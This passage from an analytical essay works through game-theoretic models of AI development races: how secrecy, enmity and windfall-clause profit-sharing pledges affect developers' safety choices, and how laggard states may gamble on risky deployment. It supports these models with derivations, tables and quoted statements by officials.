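The best reason comes from Emery-Xu and colleagues, who proved that a race with any luck in it has a single equilibrium under public information. As the role of luck shrinks towards zero, the leader's safety in that equilibrium approaches Δ/e. Luck removes the reckless equilibria because a laggard that sometimes wins by chance is exposed to the risks of its own AI, which gives it a reason to be careful. This argument applies to laggards that choose their safety level rationally. A laggard that took no precautions out of habit or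 incompetence would still reduce a leader's safety to Δ in a race without luck.

### Secrecy as a policy

Armstrong and colleagues drew only modest advice from these results and doubted that anyone could do much to control what teams know. They suggested encouraging teams to share more about their capabilities where µ and e are low, and to keep that knowledge to themselves where either is high.

Policy could hardly create the safest condition in the model, because a developer that learns how capable it is can't easily forget it. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this condition as a lower bound on what states know, since a real state is likely to have at least some understanding of how to build the technology. AI researchers in 2013 were closer to it.

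Each team also has a reason to measure its own capability, even though both are worse off if both do. Armstrong and colleagues don't examine this, but it can be worked out from their model. Take two ignorant teams with e = 1 and µ = 1. Each chooses a safety of 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If one secretly measures its capability, x, while the other still chooses 0.5, the informed team's best safety level is (x + 0.5)/2, and its average payoff rises to 0.27. The risk of disaster falls slightly, from 50% to 48%, because the informed team is most careful when it is most likely to win. The other team has the same reason to measure its own capability. If both do, and each expects the other to have done so, the average payoff drops to 0.17 and the risk rises to 67%.

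This leaves policymakers to choose between private and public information, and in the model the better choice depends on quantities that nobody can measure well. At e = 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42% if µ is 1, but raises it from 5% to 12% if µ is 4. To tell which case applied, a government would need to know how much speed a developer can gain by dropping precautions.

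Secrecy may also raise enmity. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that it can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. In their model, with two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, switching from public to private information lowers the risk from 42% to 33%. If the teams instead stayed open and this reduced their enmity to 0.5, the risk would fall to 23%. Openness gives a lower risk than secrecy if it brings enmity below about 0.76. At µ = 4, enmity would have to fall much further, to below about 0.34.

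Secrecy can also leave a competitor with false beliefs about its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what it had. The case suggests that secrecy carries a danger the 2013 model leaves out, since teams in that model may lack information but never hold false beliefs about how capabilities are distributed.

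#### What developers might be open about

Teams in the 2013 model can learn about each other's capabilities without becoming more capable themselves, but in practice openness often helps rivals advance. For instance, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb programme by a year or two.

Bostrom therefore considers the kinds of openness separately. He worries most about publishing source code and scientific results, because this narrows the differences between developers and makes the final stage of a race closer. He imagines a leader that needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling its AI after the rest of the system is finished. If its rivals are less than six months behind, it may have to give up its lead to do that work. A leader whose safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one would face a similar problem. In the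 2013 model's terms, publishing code shrinks the gap Δ.

He is much more favourable to openness about safety techniques, which he considers clearly good so long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance, because it might build trust and so, in the model's terms, lower e.

He considers the effects of openness about capabilities mixed. It may intensify the race, as it can in the 2013 model, but it would also help governments and the public prepare, and could bring more investment in controlling AI when the danger is close. The model includes none of these benefits, since only the competitors learn anything in it. It therefore omits part of the case for openness, even in the conditions where it favours secrecy.

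Bostrom also considers timing important. If the dangerous stage of AI development is still far off, results published now would probably have spread by then anyway, so publishing them does little to make the final race closer. A project could start open and close later, but if everyone knows that it can close, its early openness is a weak promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

Bostrom also mentions a trusted, neutral third party that would monitor progress at the different organisations and help them coordinate at key points. The monitor could know every team's capability without sharing it, which would keep the teams in the private-information condition. This might avoid some of the conflict between secrecy and trust, although the monitor's actions could still reveal information. For example, if it called for a joint slowdown, the teams might guess that the race was close. Emery-Xu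 and colleagues note that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, because states can then make their own restraint depend on what the others do.

#### What developers do in practice

In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly publish results about their capabilities and still invest significantly in safety. They think the 2013 model failed to predict this because research is uncertain, which makes cutting corners less rewarding even for developers who know that they are close. This is some evidence against the model, but it isn't conclusive, because we can't tell from a laboratory's safety spending how much more it would have done without rivals.

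Published results also fall well short of the model's public information, where every team knows every capability exactly. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, who wrote the paper, see less secrecy today than in the nuclear arms race, but expect racing to increase it. Armstrong and colleagues fix what the teams know before the race starts. If Rendall and his co-authors are right, a fiercer race would push developers from public towards private information, whether or not µ and e made private information safer.

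## When a rival's victory counts as worse than disaster

Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities (e) above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Their equations still work there, with one correction. The results below extend those equations to two teams with e above 1, and are a new derivation that is not in their paper.

When e is at most 1, it is the highest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win. A risk can't exceed 100%, so larger values need another interpretation. A team with e = 2 considers certain disaster as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of its own safe win and a 50% chance of its rival's. At e = 4, it would choose disaster over any such gamble that gave the rival more than a 25% chance. In general, a team with e above 1 prefers disaster when the rival's chance of winning is greater than 1/e.

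A team values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, and a disaster at 0. A losing team still wants the winner to be careful if e is below 1, but once e exceeds 1, the rival's safe win has negative value and the loser hopes the winner's AI will fail.

### Safety when e is above 1

The gain and cost of a small cut in safety take the same form when e is above 1, so two of the original equilibria carry over unchanged. Teams with no information choose

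s = µ/(2e),

and teams that know only their own capability, x, choose

s(x) = x/(1 + e),

with full safety as the ceiling in both cases. Both levels shrink towards zero as enmity grows. With µ = 1, ignorant teams choose a safety of 0.5 at e = 1, 0.25 at e = 2 and 0.125 at e = 4.

The public-information formula, Δ/e, is the one that needs correcting. It describes a leader who takes as many precautions as it can while the laggard still prefers losing to overtaking. A laggard with e above 1 never prefers losing, because a loss is worth less than zero and a win with any chance of success is worth more. It overtakes whenever it can. But it can't cut its safety below zero, and at zero its score is simply its capability. The leader can match that score with a safety level equal to its lead:

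s = Δ,

or full safety if the lead is at least 1. With more safety it would lose, and with less it would only make its own win more dangerous. Enmity has dropped out of the formula. (Using Δ/e regardless would give a risk of 92% at e = 4 and µ = 1, when the correct figure is 67%.)

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with µ = 1.

| Enmity e | No information | Private information | Public information |
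|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| 4 | 88% | 87% | 67% |

For e up to 1, ignorance is always the safest condition. Public information is equally safe at e = 1.5 and the safest above that. At e = 3, ignorance becomes the most dangerous condition, though the margin is less than a percentage point at e = 4. The order is then the exact opposite of the one Armstrong and colleagues describe for maximal enmity. With a larger µ, public information becomes the safest condition at a higher e, about 1.7 if µ is 2 and about 2.6 if µ is 4.

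### Why openness becomes the safest condition

At low enmity, not knowing who is ahead makes teams safer because a small cut in safety seldom changes who wins. But a team with high enough enmity will give up any amount of safety for even a slightly better chance of winning. A leader that knows the size of its lead is already certain to win, so more enmity gives it no reason to cut safety further.

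In the earlier example of teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, raising e from 0.5 to 4 lowers the stronger team's safety from 0.6 to 0.18 with private information, but only from 0.4 to 0.2 with public information. Safety falls further with private information because the stronger team can't rule out a rival just behind or just ahead of it. With public information, the laggard's capability limits the fall, because the laggard is already willing to drop every precaution at e = 1 and can do nothing more at e = 4.

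Even with public information, two races in three end in disaster, and it is the safest condition only because the others have become more dangerous. Public information also makes building trust less useful at first. If two teams with no information reduce their enmity from 4 to 1, the risk falls from 88% to 50%. With public information, the same reduction doesn't lower the risk, which starts to fall only once enmity drops below 1.

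The result also depends on the leader being certain to win. If the laggard could win by luck, a bitter leader would again have something to gain by cutting its own safety.

### Sabotage and war

In the model, a team can cause a disaster only by winning with an unsafe AI, so a losing team that would prefer a disaster cannot cause one.

Real states can try to stop a rival from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states that fear losing to sabotage a rival's AI projects, and propose a deterrence regime based on that threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. They think deterrence might gain time but could also lead to escalation. For example, a state might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was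 training its most advanced system there.

Suppose the model also let the laggard start a war that is as bad for everyone as an AI disaster, and so worth 0. This option would matter most when e is above 1. With e below 1, the laggard would never start the war, because the leader's victory is worth (1 − e)s to it, which is at least 0. With e = 2 and a leader whose safety is 0.8, the laggard expects −0.8 from losing and prefers the war. If the leader's safety is only 0.1, losing is worth −0.1 and the laggard has much less reason to attack. The leader's safety equals its lead, so the long leads that make a race safest would also give the laggard the strongest motive for war, and with public information, the laggard would know how long the lead was. The ranking in the table might not hold if the model included this option.

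Whether states would go so far is uncertain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. But they think either state might risk nuclear war rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis. Taking that risk wouldn't prove an enmity above 1, because a state can accept some risk of a catastrophe without preferring the catastrophe to a rival's victory.

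### What officials and commentators have said

The same caution applies to public statements about falling behind in AI. A person with only a modest e might still accept a small chance of disaster to avoid losing. An e above 1 means that the person would prefer a certain disaster to a rival's certain and safe success.

In March 2025 (the date Sobolik gives in *Embodied AI*), the US senator Ted Cruz talked with Elon Musk about the chance that machines would take over. Musk put it at 10 to 20% within ten years. Cruz thought the risk worth taking to beat China, according to Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*. Accepting a 20% risk requires an e of only 0.2 if victory is certain once disaster is avoided, or one third if each side would then have an even chance of winning.

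Cruz also joked that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. That compares two disasters, whereas enmity compares a disaster with a rival's safe success. The model treats every disaster as equally bad for everyone, whoever builds the AI. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, likewise told the news service that a catastrophe would leave both countries "in the same boat". Later in 2025, after a Senate hearing with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Cruz called a Chinese victory "catastrophic", as Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reported. That word alone doesn't show whether he thought losing would be better or worse than an AI disaster.

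On 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy in which its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the military to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and told staff to approach risk tradeoffs as if they were at war. His sentence is about military AI in general, and it compares risks, which depend on both the likelihood and the severity of each outcome. If the failure he had in mind was a faulty weapon or planning tool, many people would agree that losing a war is worse. This would technically put e above 1, but only because the failure is mild, and a faulty American weapon isn't a disaster that both sides share.

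Statements about the "biggest risk" are ambiguous in the same way. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the phrase to China getting ahead in AI, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote a similar line from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Suppose an official with an e of 0.3 sees a 30% chance of a safe Chinese victory and a 1% chance of disaster. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.09 from a Chinese victory and 0.01 from disaster. This official can sincerely call China the bigger risk while thinking a disaster would be more than three times as bad as a safe Chinese victory.

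Some commentators describe defeat as a threat to survival, which suggests a much higher e. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of AI progress reportedly influenced US policy circles, wrote that the survival of the free world would be at stake. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, sees a potentially existential race with China, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this remark and several like it.

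Even these remarks don't amount to preferring disaster. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a healthy lead partly so that it could use some of it to make AI safe, much as the leader in the model does. He would have little reason to want that if he cared only about beating China.

The nearest thing to an enmity above 1 is the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which, taken literally, means that death is better than a rival's victory. Hendrycks and colleagues, who recall the slogan, explain it more cautiously as the view that losing was worse than *risking* nuclear war, which requires only an enmity below 1. They also recall a much stricter standard from the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about three chances in a million that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

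President Trump and his allies instead dispute how likely a disaster is, which leaves open how they would rank one against a Chinese victory. On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising "things that won't happen". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports that he thought winning would help to deal with the risks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) says that he and his allies dismiss the laboratories' concerns as overblown or self-serving. A government that thinks disaster impossible will neglect safety at any e above 0, so slightly reducing its hostility to China would not make it more careful, though evidence about the danger might.

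All these statements come from the debate in the United States, but in the model both sides have the same level of enmity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investments showed it racing to build AI with general human-level abilities.

### Whether losing could be worse

One reply is that a disaster would be much worse than defeat. Rendall and his co-authors argue that losing control of superintelligent AI could be far worse than losing the race or even provoking a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's complete dominance, although they set this point aside in their main argument. If they are right, e is below 1 by definition, and some later models of racing and pausing include that assumption.

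This reply is convincing if "disaster" means extinction, since the loser dies too. It is weaker for smaller disasters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, count any event that kills at least 100 million people as catastrophic. Someone who expected a rival's victory to bring permanent totalitarian rule could without contradiction think it worse than a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. Enmity can therefore exceed 1 without any wish for human extinction, but only if the disaster is survivable and the defeat is lasting.

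The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that defeat would not last. They say that competition in AI has no finish line and that a lead brings only small, temporary rewards, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. Competitors could still see from its success that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, but those leads depended on factories and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy.

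The main objection to their argument is that AI could improve itself, letting a small lead grow quickly. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure, but add that even a fast-growing lead would not help a country that lost control of its own AI. They also doubt that a slight lead would be enough for domination. A country might need to be fifteen levels of capability ahead rather than one, and until then its rival could steal its models or sabotage its work. If so, losing narrowly would be much less harmful than talk of survival implies, and e would be low.

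Both pairs of critics also worry that talk of a race could bring one about, because each side treats the other's words and investments as signs of hostile intent. A version of this danger appears in the public-information model if the leader has to guess the laggard's enmity. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the leader can choose a safety of 0.4 if the laggard's e is 0.5. If the laggard's officials talk as though defeat were worse than death and the leader believes them, it will choose 0.2. The risk of disaster then rises from 60% to 80%, although the laggard's preferences haven't changed.

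## Sharing the winner's gains: the windfall clause model

Competitors can also lower enmity (e) by agreeing before the race that the winner will share its gains. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, designed such an agreement for companies. A firm that signs must give away part of its profits if they ever reach an unprecedented size, which the proposal puts at roughly 1% of world output a year. In an illustrative schedule, the firm gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A firm earning 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of its profits. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

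O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted the windfall clause to spread wealth and help people who lose their jobs to AI. They hoped firms would sign early, while a windfall seemed so unlikely that the promise cost little. A year later, Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack added the clause to the 2013 race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They found that it could also make the race safer, because losing matters less to a firm if much of the winner's prize goes to causes that the losing firm values.

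### How a pledge changes enmity

In their model, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms may not value the donations as highly as money they keep, so the model includes a "donation enmity", d, measured on the same scale as e. At d = 0 a firm is as happy to see the prize donated as to keep it, and at d = 1 the donation is as bad as a disaster. If the winner's safety is s, the expected payoffs are

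winner: (1 − τd)s

loser: (1 − τd − (1 − τ)e)s

Both firms lose τd because of where the donations go. Only the loser minds the part that the rival keeps, and that part has shrunk to 1 − τ. Dividing the loss from a rival's safe win by the loss from a disaster gives the new enmity:

effective enmity = (1 − τ)e ÷ (1 − τd).

The firms then behave as they would in the 2013 model with this lower enmity. With public information, for example, the leader's safety is the gap Δ divided by effective enmity, capped at 1.

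If d is 0, pledging half the prize halves enmity. A higher d, meaning a less attractive cause, makes the same pledge less effective because it lowers the value of a safe outcome, which makes a disaster a smaller loss. If d is 0.4, for example, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 takes a pledge of 62.5%.

### What a pledge does to risk

Without a windfall clause, two firms with µ = 1, public information and enmity e = 1 run a 67% risk of disaster. If both pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk to 42%. Each firm's average payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.44, even though the winner gives away half its prize. If the firms' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, for example, the pledge raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4.

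Bova and colleagues give formulas only for public information, but they expect much the same results in the other two conditions. The table shows the results of putting effective enmity into the 2013 formulas for all three conditions. The values are again for two firms with µ = 1 and e = 1, but with a donation enmity of 0.4.

| Pledge | Effective enmity | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information | Average payoff, public information |
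|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 0.17 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 40% | 64% | 60% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 20% | 59% | 49% | 0.28 |
| 75% | 0.36 | 0% | 51% | 31% | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0% | 42% | 15% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |

Pledges are least effective when information is private, where the risk stays above a third until the firms pledge everything. When information is public, the largest pledge is also best for the firms, because they value the extra safety more than the profits they give up.

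The pledges in the original proposal are much smaller. Under its illustrative schedule, even a firm whose profits equalled half of world output would give away only about 44% of them. With e = 1 and d = 0, a pledge of that size would lower the public-information risk from 67% to 46%. A firm whose profits equalled 2% of world output would give away 10% of them, which would lower the risk only to 63%.

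A smaller prize also lowers the risk in a race model with a different structure. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Part of the industry's value is a prize that a laboratory is more likely to win if it finishes early, and the laboratories share the rest equally. In the baseline, the prize is half of the total value (equivalent to e = 0.75) and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize is only a quarter of the total (e = 0.5), the risk falls to 49%. Gan assumes the 75% as a starting point, so the size of the fall is more informative than either level. Awarding the prize by lottery, regardless of speed, would lower the risk to 12%. That is still twice the risk under a common limit on research, because each laboratory considers only part of the danger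 it adds.

### Whether firms would sign

A firm would benefit from its rivals' pledges even if it made none itself, so Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. Each firm then compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has. If everyone pledges the whole prize, all the firms choose full safety and each gets 1 − d. Signing is worthwhile if 1 − d is more than a firm expects to get without the clause.

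For two firms with µ = 2 and e = 0.5, they find that signing a full pledge benefits a firm as long as d is no higher than about 0.4. The limit rises as the race gets more dangerous. Their formula gives 0.56 if µ falls to 1, and 0.67 if µ stays at 2 but five firms compete. Both limits are above e, so a firm might sign even if it would rather see a rival keep the prize than see the donations made, because without the clause the rival's victory would often end in disaster.

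The firms have least to gain from a pledge when the race is already safe. When there is no information, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is zero even without a clause, and a full pledge appeals to two firms only if d is below 0.25.

Requiring every signature also lets a single firm block the clause. The original proposal binds each signatory separately, but investors might then prefer firms that haven't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could donate shares instead of cash and give new investors a prior claim on the profits. They admit that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

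### When the leader is already known

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall will no longer want to sign the clause. Bova and colleagues are more optimistic. Suppose two firms know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, with e = 0.5 and d = 0.4. Without a clause, the leader's safety and expected payoff are both 0.4. A pledge of 71% lowers effective enmity to 0.2, the size of the capability gap, so the leader chooses full safety. Its payoff rises to 0.71, and the laggard's rises from 0.2 to 0.57. In general, a leader that isn't already fully safe gains from a pledge just large enough to make it fully safe, provided d is below 1/(1 + s), where s is its safety without the clause.

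They conclude that firms that signed early would have no incentive to leave mid-race, but their payoffs don't fully support this. When d is 0.4, an early pledge of the whole prize gives the leader 0.6. Without the clause, the leader's payoff equals its safety, Δ/e. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5, a leader therefore does better without the clause if its lead is more than 0.3, which happens in 49% of races. At e = 1, a leader does better without the clause in 16% of races.

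Leaving would not always be dangerous, because about half of those leaders at e = 0.5 are far enough ahead to be fully safe without a clause. The others could agree with the laggard on a smaller pledge that still gave full safety, and Bova and colleagues expect the winner to want a weaker clause. But if the firms couldn't renegotiate in time, the leader would leave and its safety would drop to between 0.6 and 1.

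### Enmity that money doesn't reduce

The model assumes that the winner can divide the prize and give any part of it away. This assumption fits profits better than power. Suppose a firm has an enmity e of 0.9, with 0.3 from lost profits and 0.6 from fear that its rival will dominate it. A pledge by the winner to donate all the profits would still leave e at 0.6, even if everyone likes the causes. At µ = 1 with public information, the risk would fall from 63% to 48%. For a state with an e of 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from money, the same pledge would reduce e to 1 and leave the risk at 67%.

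Bova and colleagues mention that the prize could also be market share or economic power, but they don't explain how a winner would give these away. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares profits without sharing control of the AI. Even if a firm donated shares, those shares would carry no votes. O'Keefe and colleagues are sympathetic to the objection to this, but consider control a harder question and hope an agreement about profits would be a useful start.

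Dislike of a rival's values can make a windfall clause counterproductive. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the winning firm's management would probably choose where the donations go. A chief executive who owns 10% of a firm normally has a claim to 10% of its profits. If the firm donates half its profits, that claim falls to 5% of the total, but the executive may direct the donated 50% to favourite causes, possibly political ones. Rivals with opposing politics would then have more reason to win.

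Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and the losers value the donations equally, so this problem doesn't arise in their model. But a small change to their payoffs would add it. Suppose each firm values its own causes as much as profit but has a donation enmity of 0.7 toward its rival's causes. With e = 0.5, a pledge of half the prize raises effective enmity to 0.6, the average of 0.5 and 0.7. At µ = 1, the public-information risk rises from 42% to 48%.

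As a remedy, the post proposes that all firms name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as every person in equal shares. One commenter replied that the original proposal already sends the money to trusts outside the developer's control. The post's author answered that no firm seemed to have set up a legally binding trust of this kind.

Anthropic's recent plan to share its wealth leaves the choice of causes open. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares to a fund if stockholders approve, and its board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic will wholly own the fund, which may not use the shares for lobbying or political giving. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has settled who will choose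 the beneficiaries of its wealth-sharing plans. In the worked example, a 5% pledge by both firms would lower the risk only from 67% to 65%, even if both liked the causes.

### Keeping the promise after victory

A winner no longer needs its rivals to be careful, so it has little reason to pay. In a 2020 critique, later made public in the forum post *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike imagines a firm that owes $10 trillion for a single year. The firm could rationally spend almost that much looking for a loophole. If the clause's drafters had spent $10 million on it, they would be outspent a million to one. Leike doubts that courts have ever dealt with a mismatch much above a thousand to one. A commenter objected that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, and that the evidence and the judge then matter more.

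*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English contract law, finds that a firm could often gain by breaking its promise before the windfall arrives. A judge might dismiss the expected windfall as speculation and award little compensation. The firm could also sell its most promising technology to a buyer that hadn't signed, and a court wouldn't reverse the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. The price would count towards the firm's profits under the clause, so O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the firm would gain nothing from such a sale. This holds for a sale at full value, but the price of an unproven technology might fall below the clause's threshold. The legal analysis recommends basing the clause on a special class of shares, because English courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over something unique than to make it pay money.

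As further protection, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the organisations that distribute the money could own part of the firm, have the firm pay their legal fees, and get access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They concede that none of this would guarantee payment by one of the most powerful organisations in the world. Bova and colleagues also recognise that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings, but they argue that firms gain so much from a clause that they have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit. This explains why firms would want to make a binding promise before the race, but not how they could make one.

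Doubts about payment would affect the race before anyone won it, because firms choose their level of safety based on what they expect the winner to do. In the example with e = 1 and d = 0, a pledge of half the prize lowers the risk from 67% to 42% if both firms are sure that the winner will pay. If they see only a 40% chance of payment, the pledge has the same effect as a 20% pledge that is sure to be paid, and the risk falls only to 59%.

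## The Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model: when a laggard cuts corners

In the 2013 model, only the winner runs its AI, but real states can deploy a dangerous technology while they are still behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) allow for this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about races between states. In their model, a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one, depending on whether the laggard holds back or takes the risk of deploying.

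### Waiting or deploying

Two states compete to deploy a new technology, and the first to succeed gains a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. Each state sees the other's level before choosing, so the model leaves out the uncertainty about a rival's capability that Emery-Xu and colleagues study.

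In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. At level 1 it has only one version, which it understands poorly. At level 2 it can choose between its strongest version and a weaker one that it understands better. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Versions of a weapon can differ in how a state uses it as well as in its design. President Eisenhower, for example, let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made both a fast defence and an unintended nuclear war more likely.

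A deployment below level 3 can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the race goes on. The risk of disaster is δ₀ for a state's strongest version and a smaller δ₁ for a version one level below that. If both states deploy in the same period, the stronger version is tried first, and the order is random if the versions are equally strong.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1, so e is enmity as defined earlier. Stafford and colleagues assume e is below 1. If neither state ever deploys, each gets between 0 and −e.

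Stafford, Trager and Dafoe look for equilibria in which both states follow the same rule and base their choices only on the current knowledge levels. If there are several such equilibria, they report the one with the lowest risk of disaster, so their results describe the best case.

### When waiting is an equilibrium

Waiting can pay because a state that reaches level 3 wins safely. Suppose both states are at level 2 and both wait. Each is equally likely to reach level 3 first, so each expects to lose e/2. If one state deploys the weaker version instead, it ends the race at once with probability p, by winning or by causing a disaster. It then escapes the expected loss of e/2 but accepts a disaster risk of δ₁. Waiting is therefore an equilibrium if

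pe ≤ 2δ₁.

In that range, the race carries no risk at all.

A laggard at level 1 has the same chance p of ending the race, but it must accept the larger risk δ₀. Stafford and colleagues prove that, for certain ranges of the other parameters, the laggard gambles once pe passes a second, higher threshold. High enmity can partly make up for a weak technology, and vice versa, but if either is low enough, the laggard holds back however high the other is.

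### A laggard that gambles

One of the paper's examples sets δ₀ at 11%, δ₁ at 1% and the chance of moving up a level at 1% per period. If p is 14%, each deployment by the laggard has a 3% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and an 86% chance of neither. The leader's weaker version has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster.

When the laggard's deployment ends the race, the result is a disaster 11 times out of 14, for an average loss of 0.79. But if the laggard waits, the leader will probably win. With these values, the laggard's expected loss from waiting is 0.52 when e is 0.5 and 0.88 when e is 0.9, so it waits in the first case and deploys in the second. The table shows the resulting risk that the race ends in disaster.

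| Enmity e | One state ahead | Both states at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

The laggard starts to gamble when e is about 0.79. At e = 0.9, gambling raises its chance of winning from 3% to 11% and the risk of disaster from 7% to 41%. The leader's expected loss rises from 0.09 to 0.51, while the laggard's falls slightly. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy something equally strong at a risk of 1% instead of 11%, and the danger mostly disappears.

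A less capable laggard needs more enmity before it will gamble. If p is 12%, so that it wins only 1% of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.94. If p is 11.1%, it does not gamble at any e below 1.

The other half of the result, that a close race is more dangerous at moderate enmity, is much weaker in this example. At e = 0.5 the risk is almost the same when the states are tied as when one is ahead, because the leader deploys its weaker version whether or not the laggard has caught up. The difference can be larger when research is faster. In another example from the paper, where states have a 25% chance of moving up each period and e is 0.3, the risk can be 3.7% with one state ahead and 8.7% when they are tied.

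This differs from the 2013 model with public information, where a smaller gap never makes the leader safer. It also differs from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the firm that is behind always races in the equilibrium with pauses. Its racing adds no risk until it catches up, because risk depends only on the more capable firm. Some laboratory evidence is consistent with laggards gambling. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found that players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often.

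Stafford and colleagues also relaxed a few of the model's simplifications. Their results still hold if a disaster hurts only the state that caused it or if more than two states compete, and they mostly hold if level 3 is no safer than the others. With three states at intermediate enmity, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement.

Taken literally, the result gives other countries a reason to interfere in a race with a gambling laggard, either by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading the model this way. They would rather reduce enmity, or use rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying. Helping the laggard could easily go wrong, because a laggard too weak to gamble becomes dangerous as it improves. They see the same problem with espionage and leaks, which might close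 the gap between two bitter rivals but might also turn a harmless laggard into a capable one.

### When a safer technology makes the race more dangerous

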